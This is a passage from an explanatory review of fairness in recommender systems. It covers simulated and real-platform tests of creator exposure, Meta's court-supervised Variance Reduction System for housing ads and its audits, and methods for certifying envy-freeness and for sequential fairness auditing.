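Most researchers use simulations because few have long-term access to a large platform's users, as Pisani (2025) explains in *On the Longitudinal Impact of Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) simulated about 50 rounds on four datasets of films, music and consumer products. In each round, every user received 30 recommendations and picked one at random. They then added the choices to the data and retrained the model. They tested eight personalized recommendation methods and two ways of reordering lists to reduce popularity bias.

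Without reordering, the recommended items gained popularity much faster than they would have with random recommendations, which would add about one interaction per item per round on the Epinions product data. Several of the most accurate methods also recommended fewer and fewer different items over time.

Reordering reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation on MovieLens 1M, but the effect was noticeable only at high strengths. On Epinions, where the data cover a much smaller share of possible user-item pairs, the effect was often small. For one method, the gap in recommendation quality between popular and less popular items grew over time.

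Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that properly configured interventions can have a lasting effect. However, they reordered the lists in every round, so they showed that the effect lasts while the intervention continues, but not that it would last after the operator stopped intervening. The average Epinions user began with about 35 recorded interactions, and the simulation added 50 random choices, so by the end most of the data was simulated. Creators and users could not leave the simulation, so it tested whether fairer exposure lasts but not whether they would stay.

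### What happened on real platforms

Experiments on real platforms support part of the long-term argument by showing that creators respond to attention. *Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which LinkedIn's feed raised the ranking of posts by people who would otherwise receive little feedback. Compared with a feed that ignored creators' interests, this increased the number of creators who returned from one week to the next by 5.26%. A more refined model added another 3.5%, but that difference could have been due to chance. LinkedIn set the strength of the first adjustment so that it did not reduce readers' engagement.

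The video app Kwai reserved 2% of exposure for a system that matches each new video with 200 people likely to respond to it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Creator-Side Recommender System* that after 21 days, the number of creators posting each day was 2.9% higher than under the previous system. The previous system already favoured new videos with little exposure, so the gain came from choosing better audiences as well as from giving newcomers a chance. The researchers say user satisfaction did not fall, but give no figures.

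On another video platform, small creators who received 266% more exposure made only 5.87% more videos, with no loss of quality, according to Hu, Huang and Zhang's *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*. The effect was stronger for those who were already more popular. In the three-creator simulation, a smaller proportional increase in exposure raises Creator 2's chance of staying from almost zero to 88%. Making more videos is not the same as staying, so the experiment does not refute the simulation, but it showed no sign of such a sharp threshold.

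Evidence from the social network Reddit also suggests a different curve. The simulated retention curve hardly moves until exposure approaches 10%, whereas on Reddit, posting rose steeply with the first increases in attention and then flattened. Srinivasan (2023) used AI-written comments to give randomly chosen posts more attention. The comments led people to post more, and the first few had the most effect. In a separate analysis, people whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month.

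Evidence that users benefit is weaker. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues removed half of small creators' videos from the pool available to some viewers. Average watch time rose by 0.33%, so showing small creators' videos reduced watch time, at least in the short run. But the most active viewers, who tended to want more variety, watched less after the removal. Small creators could still reach everyone else, so the test could not measure what would happen if they gave up and left. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) describes a three-week test of ways to distribute new content and reports that its designers typically saw a trade-off between user satisfaction and the amount of new content shown.

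Such tests are difficult to design because boosted creators can take viewers from those in the comparison group, which exaggerates the benefit. Kwai avoided this by dividing users and creators into groups and showing users only creators from their own group. But *The Price of Isolation* (2026) shows that a smaller choice of creators reduces engagement, and that the average loss is proportionally the same for creators as for viewers. A gain measured within one of these groups may therefore differ from the gain on the full platform.

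*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows that measures of recommendation quality and of the rate at which users leave can give conflicting results during a test, even if better recommendations bring more users in the long run. For example, an improved system might keep lukewarm users who would otherwise have left, and their presence could lower the average score.

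### When a constraint backfires

A fairness rule can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose two niche creators together receive 12% of a platform's exposure, and retention follows the curve from the three-creator example. If one creator gets all 12%, that creator has an 88% chance of staying and the other has almost none. If a rule splits the exposure equally, each creator gets 6% and has a 1.8% chance of staying, so the platform will probably lose both. An equal split would be better if retention instead followed the curve that Srinivasan found for output, where the first bit of attention brings the largest gains.

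Fairness rules can also change what people do to qualify for a good outcome. De Pasquale and colleagues cite research on hiring, lending and education in which some fairness constraints reduce a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve its qualifications, and others disrupt equality that would have existed without them. For instance, if an employer accepts a fixed share of applicants from each group regardless of skill, members of a group with few trained applicants may have less reason to pay for training.

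Creators on content platforms may change what they make in response to how items are ranked. Operators often add randomness to their rankings so that less established items get a chance. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) examines what happens when creators choose their content to maximize exposure. In its simulations with MovieLens data, more randomness led creators to make increasingly similar content with broad appeal, because a less precise system less reliably finds the few users who want something unusual. Niche content could then become rarer even though the ranking gave each niche item a better chance. The simulations assume that creators seek only exposure, so those who make niche work for its own sake might not respond this way.

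## Housing advertisements on Meta: a court-supervised constraint

Most of the fairness rules described so far have run only in simulations or short trials. In January 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began applying one to housing advertisements across the United States, under federal court supervision. The advertisements are the items, and the landlords, sellers and lenders who pay for them are the providers, but the rule protects users. It concerns how much the sex and race makeup of an advertisement's growing audience differs from that of the people who could have seen it.

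An advertiser on Meta chooses *targeting options*, such as a city, and Meta's algorithms decide which of the matching users see the advertisement. Even when the options are neutral, an algorithm that predicts who will respond can favour one group. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) alleged that Meta had discriminated for years in its delivery of housing advertisements, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people resembling their existing customers, and agreed to build the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS).

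### How the system steers an advertisement

An *impression* is one showing of an advertisement to one user. VRS compares each group's share of an advertisement's impressions with a target share. The target is based on the *eligible audience*, everyone who fits the targeting options and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta in the last 30 days. Each user is weighted by the number of advertisements they saw in that time. If the eligible audience is 100 women who saw 300 advertisements each and 100 men who saw 200 each, the women's target share is 60%.

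*Variance* here means half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and actual shares, not the statistical quantity of that name. It equals the fraction of impressions that would have to go to a different group for the shares to match. Suppose the targets for an advertisement are 55% White, 20% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% other, and the actual shares are 61%, 17%, 11% and 11%. The differences are 6, 3, 4 and 1 percentage points, so the variance is 7%. Meta calculates a separate variance for sex, using what people enter in their profiles.

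Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how VRS corrects a gap. Whenever Meta has a chance to show a user an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction, which the advertisement with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The action rate is the chance that the user does what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. In an invented example, a flat's advertisement has a bid of 10, a quality score of 0.05 and an action rate of 0.015 for a particular woman. Its total value is 0.20, so it loses to a rival with a value of 0.22. VRS multiplies the bid, so if women have had too few impressions, a multiplier of 1.2 raises the total value to 0.23 and the advertisement wins.

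A trained model raises or lowers each bid based on the latest measured variance and a numerical summary of the user, but it does not receive the user's sex or race. VRS is therefore a controller that corrects a running total, like FairCo, although FairCo uses a fixed formula. Each advertisement has its own total, so VRS cannot make up for a shortfall in one by favouring the same group in another. Measurement starts once a large enough group has seen the advertisement and continues throughout the campaign, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* by Meta's vice president of civil rights (Austin, 2023).

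### Targets and results

*Coverage* is the share of housing advertisements whose variance is within a chosen limit. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) set out the agreed limits of 10% and 5%, with coverage targets that rose in three stages until December 2023. Meta had to report its results every four months, and the consulting firm Guidehouse had to verify them.

The first verification, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), covered January to April 2023. Guidehouse published four more reports with the same title, one in October 2023 and three in 2024. The table gives the percentage of advertisements within each limit, with the target in brackets.

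| Advertisements and period | Sex, 10% limit | Sex, 5% limit | Estimated race, 10% limit | Estimated race, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
| Jan–Apr 2023 | 89.7 (82.6) | 81.6 (73.2) | 77.2 (72.2) | 56.7 (54.3) |
| May–Aug 2023 | 94.5 (87.2) | 89.1 (79.1) | 81.0 (76.1) | 61.6 (57.5) |
| Sep–Dec 2023 | 94.8 (91.7) | 86.9 (84.5) | 82.3 (81.0) | 63.4 (61.0) |
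| Jan–Apr 2024 | 95.5 (91.7) | 87.5 (84.5) | 82.9 (81.0) | 64.3 (61.0) |
| May–Aug 2024 | 95.1 (91.7) | 89.0 (84.5) | 85.5 (81.0) | 68.8 (61.0) |
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
| Jan–Apr 2023 | 87.6 (80.6) | 78.1 (68.5) | 75.6 (69.7) | 52.1 (48.5) |
| May–Aug 2023 | 93.5 (84.8) | 86.7 (73.4) | 80.1 (74.0) | 57.6 (52.6) |
| Sep–Dec 2023 | 93.8 (90.2) | 83.8 (78.3) | 81.3 (80.1) | 58.8 (56.8) |
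| Jan–Apr 2024 | 94.2 (90.2) | 84.2 (78.3) | 81.4 (80.1) | 59.5 (56.8) |
| May–Aug 2024 | 93.7 (90.2) | 86.3 (78.3) | 83.8 (80.1) | 64.0 (56.8) |

Meta met every target, by as little as 1.2 percentage points for race in late 2023. The targets are lower when they also cover advertisements with fewer impressions, which makes sense because chance affects those advertisements more. If a coin toss decided whether each impression went to a man or a woman, about 7% of advertisements with 300 impressions would exceed the 5% limit, compared with about 0.1% of those with 1,000.

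The targets still leave room for very uneven delivery. In the latest period, 14.5% of the larger advertisements had a variance for race above 10%, and the settlement doesn't limit how far above 10% they can go. An advertisement can meet even the 5% limit while completely excluding a small group. If African American users have a target share of 5% and receive no impressions, the variance is exactly 5% as long as no other group falls short.

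Separate measures for sex and race also miss discrimination against combinations of the two. An advertisement could have zero variance on both measures if it went only to White men and African American women, in equal numbers, even though no White woman or African American man saw it. Ebadolahi (2025) makes this criticism for the advocacy organization Upturn in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. Ebadolahi adds that VRS does not cover other protected characteristics, such as disability and national origin, or every kind of advertisement for an economic opportunity.

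### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, with the department's consent. For each advertisement with at least 300 impressions, Meta supplied the variance and the impressions by group for both the eligible audience and the advertisement itself. Guidehouse recalculated coverage from these totals, and in all five reports its figures matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point. Guidehouse could confirm Meta's arithmetic this way, but not that Meta had counted the impressions correctly, because it had no data on individual users from the reporting periods and, as Imana and colleagues point out, ran no test advertisements.

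The settlement allowed the reviewer to request any information necessary to verify the agreed measures. When the Justice Department announced the targets, it said the court would have ultimate authority over disputes about access to this information. But the measures concern only impressions, so the reviewer's right to request information did not clearly extend to advertisers' costs or the number of people reached.

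Guidehouse tested the calculation by inventing users and advertisements and having Meta process them. The synthetic data in the 2024 reports represented ten days of delivery. Guidehouse could use this data to check how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added up impressions, but not how VRS adjusted the delivery of real advertisements.

The reviews did uncover two faults. While following up the synthetic results for Guidehouse's third report, Meta found that a software problem had made samples of eligible users too small in late 2023. According to Guidehouse's fourth report, Meta had also left some housing advertisements out of the calculation because they belonged to another category as well, such as credit, although VRS had still applied to them. Guidehouse concluded that Meta would have met the targets had neither fault occurred.

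Sampling can also make the results look better than they are. Meta calculates each target from a sample of eligible users, usually about 6,000. In a synthetic test for Guidehouse's second report, 39.2% of advertisements met the 5% limit for race when the calculation used the whole eligible audience, compared with 43.6% when it used Meta's samples. Guidehouse considered Meta's usual sample size reasonable and treated even a sample of 385 users as enough, because it gives a margin of error of five percentage points. But that margin is as large as the stricter 5% limit. Meta draws a new sample each day, so errors should partly cancel out over a longer campaign.

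### Privacy noise and estimated race

Meta estimates users' race from their surname and postal area instead of asking for it. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, gives a probability for each category, and Meta assigns a category if its probability exceeds 50%. Guidehouse found that coverage was sensitive to this threshold but accepted 50% as standard practice.

Errors in estimating group membership can make delivery look more balanced than it is. Suppose two groups each have a target of 50% of impressions but receive 40% and 60%, a variance of 10%. If the estimates assign a fifth of each group's impressions to the other group, the measured shares are 44% and 56%, and the measured variance is only 6%. Imana and colleagues cite other advertising research in which such errors led to underestimates of disparities.

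Meta then adds random noise to the counts for each estimated race. This technique, *differential privacy*, makes it harder to work out anyone's estimated race from the totals. To measure its effect, Guidehouse had Meta process the same synthetic data 30 times. Average variance rose from 5.0% without noise to 6.7% with it, and coverage at the 5% limit fell from 54.2% to 32.9%. Coverage fell this much because nearly a third of the advertisements were within one percentage point of the limit. For one advertisement, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its impressions never changed.

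Noise usually raises variance because a gap near zero has little room to shrink. Meta also tested noise on a sample of real housing advertisements and found that it reduced coverage on average. In its fifth report, Guidehouse explained that noise can instead raise coverage if many advertisements are just above a limit or, because Meta replaces negative counts with zero, if many have few impressions. Guidehouse found that the first exception did not apply in that period and judged the treatment of negative counts reasonable.

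The noise therefore probably did not help Meta pass, but it makes the figure for any single advertisement unreliable. An outsider who finds a skewed advertisement cannot easily show that Meta's figure is wrong, since noise might explain the difference. Imana and colleagues say that Meta did not disclose the strength of the noise in its public documents or to the reviewer. But Guidehouse's fifth report refers to a compliance agreement that defines the noise settings.

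### One woman and a hundred men

The most serious criticism is that VRS counts impressions instead of people. In an example from Imana and colleagues, 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times. If the target is 50% for each sex, the variance in impressions is zero. But women make up only 1% of the advertisement's *reach*, the number of different people who saw it, so the variance in reach is 49%.

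The settlement gives no reason for counting impressions. One possible reason is that people overlook advertisements, so a second or third showing has some value. But the hundredth showing to the same woman doesn't help other women looking for a flat. A measure could therefore count at most three showings per person, which would give women 3 of the 103 counted impressions in the example. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach alone, and Ebadolahi makes fairly distributed reach the first requirement for a non-discriminatory system.

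The target shares have a related problem. They depend on how many advertisements people saw in the last 30 days, so a group to which Meta has shown fewer advertisements in general gets a lower target for housing too. Ebadolahi argues that the goal should not depend on past delivery. A count of eligible people would meet that requirement better, but it would give someone who rarely opens the app as much weight as someone who uses it all day.

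### What VRS does to reach and cost

To find out what VRS does in practice, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, half to study race and half to study gender. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switched VRS on. Because Meta does not allow housing advertisements to run without that label, they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, with an audience of voters from North Carolina.

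VRS reduced variance. For race, all 18 advertisements without it had a variance above 10%. With it, all 18 were below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. For gender, 15 of 18 were already below 5% without VRS. The researchers couldn't see Meta's targets, so they estimated them from the average result of the advertisements with VRS, which almost guarantees that those advertisements look close to the target. However, a second estimate, based on how many people in each group Meta had matched to real accounts, gave nearly the same baseline, so the finding does not depend on which estimate is used.

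With VRS, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Advertisers cannot see these effects because Meta does not report how VRS changes their bids.

Lower reach can lead to *levelling down*, in which the gap closes because the better-off group loses while the other gains nothing. If an advertisement reached 1,200 men and 800 women without VRS, and 750 of each with it, the audience would be balanced but fewer women would have seen it. Both groups lost reach in four of six comparisons using the hair advertisement. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. Neither the settlement nor its coverage targets prevent this. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that total impressions not fall, and having Meta bear part of the cost.

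They also tested an alternative that splits the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of comparisons, each group's reach was higher and the cost per person was lower than with VRS. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. Meta would also have to split the budget itself, because it bars housing advertisers from targeting by gender. Still, the test suggests that much of the extra cost comes from the design of VRS rather than from the goal of a balanced audience.

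These were small, one-day campaigns, and VRS took a few hours to start working. The two advertisements in each pair also had different audiences, to stop them bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. A campaign that runs for weeks could have a higher or lower average cost.

Ebadolahi's explainer draws on this evaluation, so it is not separate evidence. Ebadolahi uses the findings to set out minimum standards, including keeping any extra cost small and visible to advertisers and giving independent auditors the data they need. Ebadolahi also calls on platforms to ask users which opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on predictions of relevance. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off those predictions for housing, jobs and credit.

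### Which advertisements may miss the limit

Coverage gives an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets by balancing small campaigns and leaving the largest ones uneven. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used a sample of almost 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions in total. For race, the targets allow 19% of larger advertisements to exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19% in the sample, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions.

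This calculation shows what the target permits, not what Meta did. The Justice Department said that VRS would operate on all housing advertisements. That addresses the concern that Meta would switch it off for large campaigns, but doesn't guarantee that it works equally well on them. Guidehouse's results are somewhat reassuring, because in every period and on every measure, coverage was higher for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for the full set. But the published figures don't separate campaigns of 2,000 impressions from campaigns of two million. Guidehouse had the impression totals for each advertisement, so it could have reported coverage by size, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

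### A flat that has already gone

The coverage figures also do not reflect the order of impressions, which matters when there is only one flat to let. Suppose an advertisement gets 200 impressions a day for ten days, and the target is half men and half women. During the first two days, before VRS has had much effect, 280 of the 400 impressions go to men. VRS then favours women, who receive 880 of the remaining 1,600. Each sex ends with 1,000 impressions, so the variance is zero.

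If a tenant takes the flat at the end of the second day, women have had only 30% of the impressions that could have led to a home. Their other 880 impressions advertise a flat that is no longer available. In the terms used for sequences, coverage is a long-term measure because it depends only on the final totals. Guidehouse received those totals, so it could not have detected the problem.

The result also depends on when the landlord stops the advertisement. If it stops as soon as the flat is let, its final variance is 20% and it counts as a miss. If the landlord leaves it running for another eight days, it counts as a success, although the same people had a chance to rent the flat in both cases. If the flat is let after 250 impressions and the landlord stops the advertisement at once, it has too few impressions to be counted.

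VRS probably prevents the most extreme case, in which an advertisement reaches all the men before any of the women, because it keeps measuring while the advertisement runs. It is weakest in the early hours, when it has to wait for a gap to appear. Meta could avoid that wait by starting each advertisement with bids adjusted according to how similar ones were delivered. For a single flat, the measure could exclude impressions after the letting date, if landlords reported it. For a mortgage or a development with many flats, late impressions are still useful, so the final total is a more reasonable test.

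Meta already samples the eligible audience daily, so it could also check each day's variance separately. But with 200 impressions a day, chance and privacy noise would often push a fair advertisement over the limit. A cumulative check after each day would be more stable and would still show that women had received less than their share of impressions when the flat was let.

### After June 2026

The court's supervision was due to end on June 27, 2026, and the settlement did not require Meta to keep VRS after that date. Meta still has a legal reason to avoid skewed delivery, because the Fair Housing Act still applies and the government's promise not to sue over related conduct lasted only for the agreed term. The government did permanently give up its claims from before the settlement.

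It is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS running for housing. On July 18, 2026, Austin's page still described the system as in use, but the page was last updated in December 2023. Public reporting had dwindled long before the supervision was due to end. In December 2025, the Justice Department's case page still listed only the five reports up to August 2024, although three more would have been due on the earlier schedule. Guidehouse may have continued its reviews, but the published results cover less than half of the time that VRS was to operate under supervision.

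Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit advertisements in 2023, but the settlement's coverage targets do not apply to them, so they hint at what VRS might do without enforceable targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users, close to the estimated target of 42%. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% it had without VRS. The test shows that Meta does not always apply VRS equally strongly, but it used one advertisement and three audiences, so it cannot show how VRS treats job and credit advertisements in general.

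## Certifying that no user would be better off with another user's recommendations

Meta's Variance Reduction System balances who sees a housing advertisement without considering who wants to see it. With films or songs, unequal recommendations may simply reflect different tastes. To allow for this, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) propose in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* that a system treats its users fairly if none of them would prefer another user's recommendations. Economists call this *envy-freeness* and have used it since the 1960s to judge ways of dividing land and other goods.

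### A definition based on each user's own tastes

A user's *policy* is the rule that sets the chance of each recommendation in each situation, such as after a particular song. Its *utility* for a user is the average response it would bring on a scale from 0 to 1, for example the share of recommended songs the user would like. A system is envy-free, within a tolerance ε, if for every pair of users *m* and *n*

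utility of *n*'s policy for *m* ≤ utility of *m*'s own policy for *m* + ε.

If Ana would like 40% of her own recommendations and 48% of Ben's, she envies Ben by 0.08. This measure uses only Ana's responses, so Ben's rating habits don't affect it.

Making all users equally satisfied can lead to levelling down. Using preferences modelled on Last.fm data, Do and colleagues found that pushing users towards equal satisfaction cut total utility by 10% and left 61% of users envying someone by more than 0.05. When all users get the recommendations they like best, there is no envy, because nobody else's recommendations can suit them better.

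Fairness to providers can create envy among users. In an example from the same paper, one listener gives two folk songs relevance 1 and 0, and two jazz songs 0.8 and 0.7. If exposure must be proportional to each genre's total relevance, folk gets 40% of this listener's recommendations and jazz gets 60%. A second listener has the opposite tastes and gets 60% folk and 40% jazz. The system fills each share with the better song, which gives each listener a utility of 0.88. Each would get 0.92 from the other's recommendations, so each envies the other. Do and colleagues warn that amortized rules have similar pitfalls. A rule that gives each genre the same fixed share of every user's recommendations does not create envy.

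A system can also be envy-free and still serve some people badly. Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Envy-Free but Still Unfair*, imagine 99 users who like only blue items and one who likes only red items. If everyone gets the same five blue items, the user who likes red gets nothing of interest but has nobody to envy. Do and colleagues likewise measured zero envy when they tested a recommender that gave everyone the same popular items.

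In another example from Aird and colleagues, each user gets two items of the colour they like and three of the other. Everyone is equally satisfied but envies someone, so Aird and colleagues conclude that envy can be high in a fair system. But the envy here points to a real fault, because exchanging the lists would give every user three items they like instead of two. Testing for envy works well for detecting when the system already gives someone else a list that would suit a user better, but it cannot detect a taste that the system doesn't serve for any user.

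### Why past records cannot settle it

To know whether Ana envies Ben, an auditor needs to know how Ana would respond to Ben's recommendations. This question is *counterfactual*, or about something that did not happen. The platform's records show only how Ana responded to her own recommendations. For this reason, *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) describes envy based on true preferences as difficult to measure offline.

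Weighting clicks, as FairCo does, helps only if Ana's list sometimes includes the items on Ben's. Suppose a documentary makes up one in ten of Ben's recommendations but one in 10,000 of Ana's. Each of Ana's few responses to it would have to count 1,000 times, so a single click could decide the result. If the documentary has never been recommended to Ana, the auditor has no responses to weight. The auditor could use the platform's own predictions instead, but a model that underestimates Ana's interest in documentaries would also underestimate Ana's envy.

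### The audit, one recommendation at a time

Do and colleagues propose showing Ana some of the recommendations that other users would have received in the same situation. The operator has to cooperate, because the auditor changes what real users see. A test account could not take Ana's place, since it has no tastes to discover. The auditor must also check that the experiment is ethical and that Ana's recommendations don't reveal Ben's private interests.

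The algorithm is called OCEF, for Online Certification of Envy-Freeness. It treats the audit as a *bandit problem*, in which a program learns which of several options is best by trying them. For one user, it repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the other users' policies that are still under test.
2. Show a recommendation from that policy, unless doing so might break a limit on the user's losses or the estimate for the user's own policy is not yet precise enough. In those cases, show the user's normal recommendation.
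3. Record the response and update a *confidence interval* for each policy, a range that very probably contains its true utility.
4. Drop any policy that the intervals show to be at most ε better than the user's own.
5. Stop and report envy if some policy is clearly better than the user's own. Stop and report no envy if every alternative has been dropped.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the interval for Ana's own policy is 0.38 to 0.42. The audit can drop an alternative only if its upper limit is at most 0.38 + 0.05 = 0.43, and can prove envy only if an alternative's lower limit is above 0.42.

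| Whose recommendations | Interval for Ana's utility | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's | 0.30–0.36 | Dropped |
| Cleo's | 0.37–0.45 | Needs more testing |
| Dev's | 0.43–0.47 | Envy, so the audit stops |

During the audit, Ana's average expected utility must stay at or above 1 − α times its normal level at every step, where α is the loss limit. If Ana normally likes 60% of recommendations and would like 30% of the alternatives, a limit of 5% allows the average to fall to 57%, so the audit can use at most one recommendation in ten to test alternatives.

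Do and colleagues prove that, with a probability the auditor chooses, the audit's answer is correct and the loss stays within its limit throughout. The audit can report "no envy" when there is envy of up to ε, and it can report "envy" when the difference is smaller than ε. Using different thresholds for the two verdicts ensures that the audit ends. With a single threshold, it might never reach a verdict on a policy exactly at that threshold.

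### What a certificate covers

Comparing every user with every other user would take far too long on a large platform, so the full audit draws random samples. With the settings in the paper's experiments, it tests 41 users, each against 75 other users' policies, regardless of the platform's size. If it finds no envy, it certifies with 95% confidence that at least 90% of users are *not envious*. A user counts as not envious if at most 10% of other users' policies would suit them better by more than 0.05.

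This certificate could hold even if the system served a small minority badly. The standard would allow 5% of users to envy almost everyone, and a sample of 41 users would include none of them 12% of the time. An auditor concerned about such a group would have to sample its members separately.

The researchers tested the audit on simulated users whose tastes came from Last.fm and MovieLens data. They audited two recommenders on each dataset, one envy-free and one not. The envy-free ones chose more randomly, so users got similar recommendations. Auditing these recommenders slightly reduced users' satisfaction, and a looser loss limit reduced it further. In the other recommenders, the audit made envious users more satisfied on average because it showed them recommendations they preferred. A moderately strict loss limit could shorten an audit because the extra normal recommendations gave a more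 precise baseline, but a very strict limit made the audit longer.

The number of recommendations each user must receive is a serious obstacle. With the settings for 41 users and 75 policies, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 6,800 trials for an alternative policy with a utility of 0.3, when the user's own has 0.6. If the user likes both policies equally, the limit is about 340,000. These are worst-case limits, and real audits should need fewer trials. But even a simple test that analyzes the data only once needs about 770 responses to each policy to measure a difference to within 0.05, if users like about half of what they see. For 75 alternatives and the user's own policy, that is about 58,000 responses from one person, which would take 19 months to collect at 100 recommendations a day.

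### The trouble with looking repeatedly

OCEF checks its intervals after every response. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals would be unreliable here because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The same problem affects anyone who monitors a fairness measure over time. If an auditor tests a fair system on new data each month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. With weekly tests, it is 93%. If the auditor instead tests all the data accumulated so far, the chance grows more slowly, but a false alarm is still virtually certain if the monitoring never ends.

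*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms from repeated testing in systems that use one language model to grade another's answers. A standard test with a nominal error rate of 5%, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged data streams on one dataset and 67% on another. Some of the test's apparent detections were also false alarms, because they came before the change.

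One remedy is to make each successive test stricter, but when Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) halved the permitted error rate each time in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, the tests were slow to detect real unfairness. They recommend tests that are valid whenever the auditor chooses to stop. OCEF's intervals also have this property.

### Betting that a system is unfair

In Chugg and colleagues' method, an imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system treats two groups differently. If the system is fair, no betting strategy can make a profit on average, so if the bettor becomes rich, the system is probably unfair.

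Suppose a job site shows some users an advertisement for a well-paid job. The auditor repeatedly picks one man and one equally qualified woman at random, and each time a bettor stakes half their current money that only the man sees the advertisement. The bettor's money grows by half if only the man sees it, halves if only the woman does, and stays the same if both or neither do.

| Pair | Man saw it | Woman saw it | Multiplier | Money |
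|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 1.5 | 1.69 |

The auditor declares the system unfair if the money reaches 20, as it would after eleven wins and two losses, for example. If the system is fair, wins and losses are equally likely, and the chance of *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is because 100 bettors who start with 1 unit each would still have 100 units between them on average, so on average at most five can stop with 20. This bound is called Ville's inequality. To limit the chance of wrongly declaring a fair system unfair to 1%, the auditor would raise the threshold to 100.

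If 50% of men and 30% of women saw the advertisement, this bet would reach 20 after about 80 pairs on average. If the rates were 50% and 45%, staking half the money each time would usually lose nearly all of it. Staking a tenth would work but take about 1,200 pairs. Chugg and colleagues therefore use a rule that adjusts each stake based on earlier results. The number of pairs needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a gap a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many pairs to detect.

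Few systems are perfectly equal, and a test that runs long enough will detect even a trivial difference. The method can allow a tolerance by running two bets, one for each direction, and raising the threshold to 40. Detection then depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.05, a gap of 0.06 takes at least 25 times as long to detect as a gap of 0.10. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which develops a different sequential test, also found that results were ambiguous near regulatory thresholds.

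In tests on lending, census and insurance data, the betting method kept the false alarm rate within the chosen limit and usually detected unfairness sooner than the alternatives. None of these tests involved a recommender. The method also can't prove that a system is fair if the bettor fails to make a large profit, whereas Do and colleagues' audit can certify that there is no envy.

The auditor also has to test the right definition of fairness. For systems that change over time, Chugg and colleagues define fairness as no expected gap at any step. Alternating between two creators breaks that rule even though it gives them equal totals. A bettor who noticed the pattern ABABABAB could win all eight bets and finish with 25.6 units, enough to declare the system unfair. Someone who wants equal totals and has complete records should count each creator's slots instead.

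### When the system changes

Do and colleagues assume that users' tastes and the system's policies stay fixed during the audit. They consider this reasonable if significant changes take weeks, but an audit of one user might last for months. Chugg and colleagues' basic method also assumes fixed averages and independent random samples. Their version for changing systems still limits false alarms as long as the expected gap, given everything that has happened so far, is zero at every step. It is certain to detect unfairness eventually only if the gap stays above a fixed minimum from some point on, so it may miss a gap that lasts a month and then closes.

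Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that comprehensive audits can take several months, so the certified model may be out of date by the end. In their method, the operator tells the auditor which kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor estimates the current model's gap between groups and identifies replacements that would preserve that gap. This gives the operator more freedom than earlier methods, which in effect required the model to stay unchanged, but it assumes that the auditor's samples represent the population the new model will serve.

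An auditor can also compare the gap before and after an update. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) gives an example in which the gap between two groups' false-positive rates fell by an estimated 8.5 percentage points. Even with 20,000 observations in each of seven periods, the uncertainty range for that estimate was 2.0 to 14.5 points, and the example was chosen afterwards because its result was conclusive.

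### When recommendations change the user

These methods address changes in the model or the population, but an envy audit can also change the tastes of the user being audited. Suppose Ana likes 35% of her own recommendations and at first only 20% of the documentaries recommended to Ben. After months of watching documentaries, she might come to like 50% of them. An audit that mixes in an occasional documentary would report no envy, although Ana would eventually be happier with Ben's recommendations. Conversely, if Ana enjoys an occasional documentary as a novelty but would tire of a steady supply, the audit would report envy where there was none.

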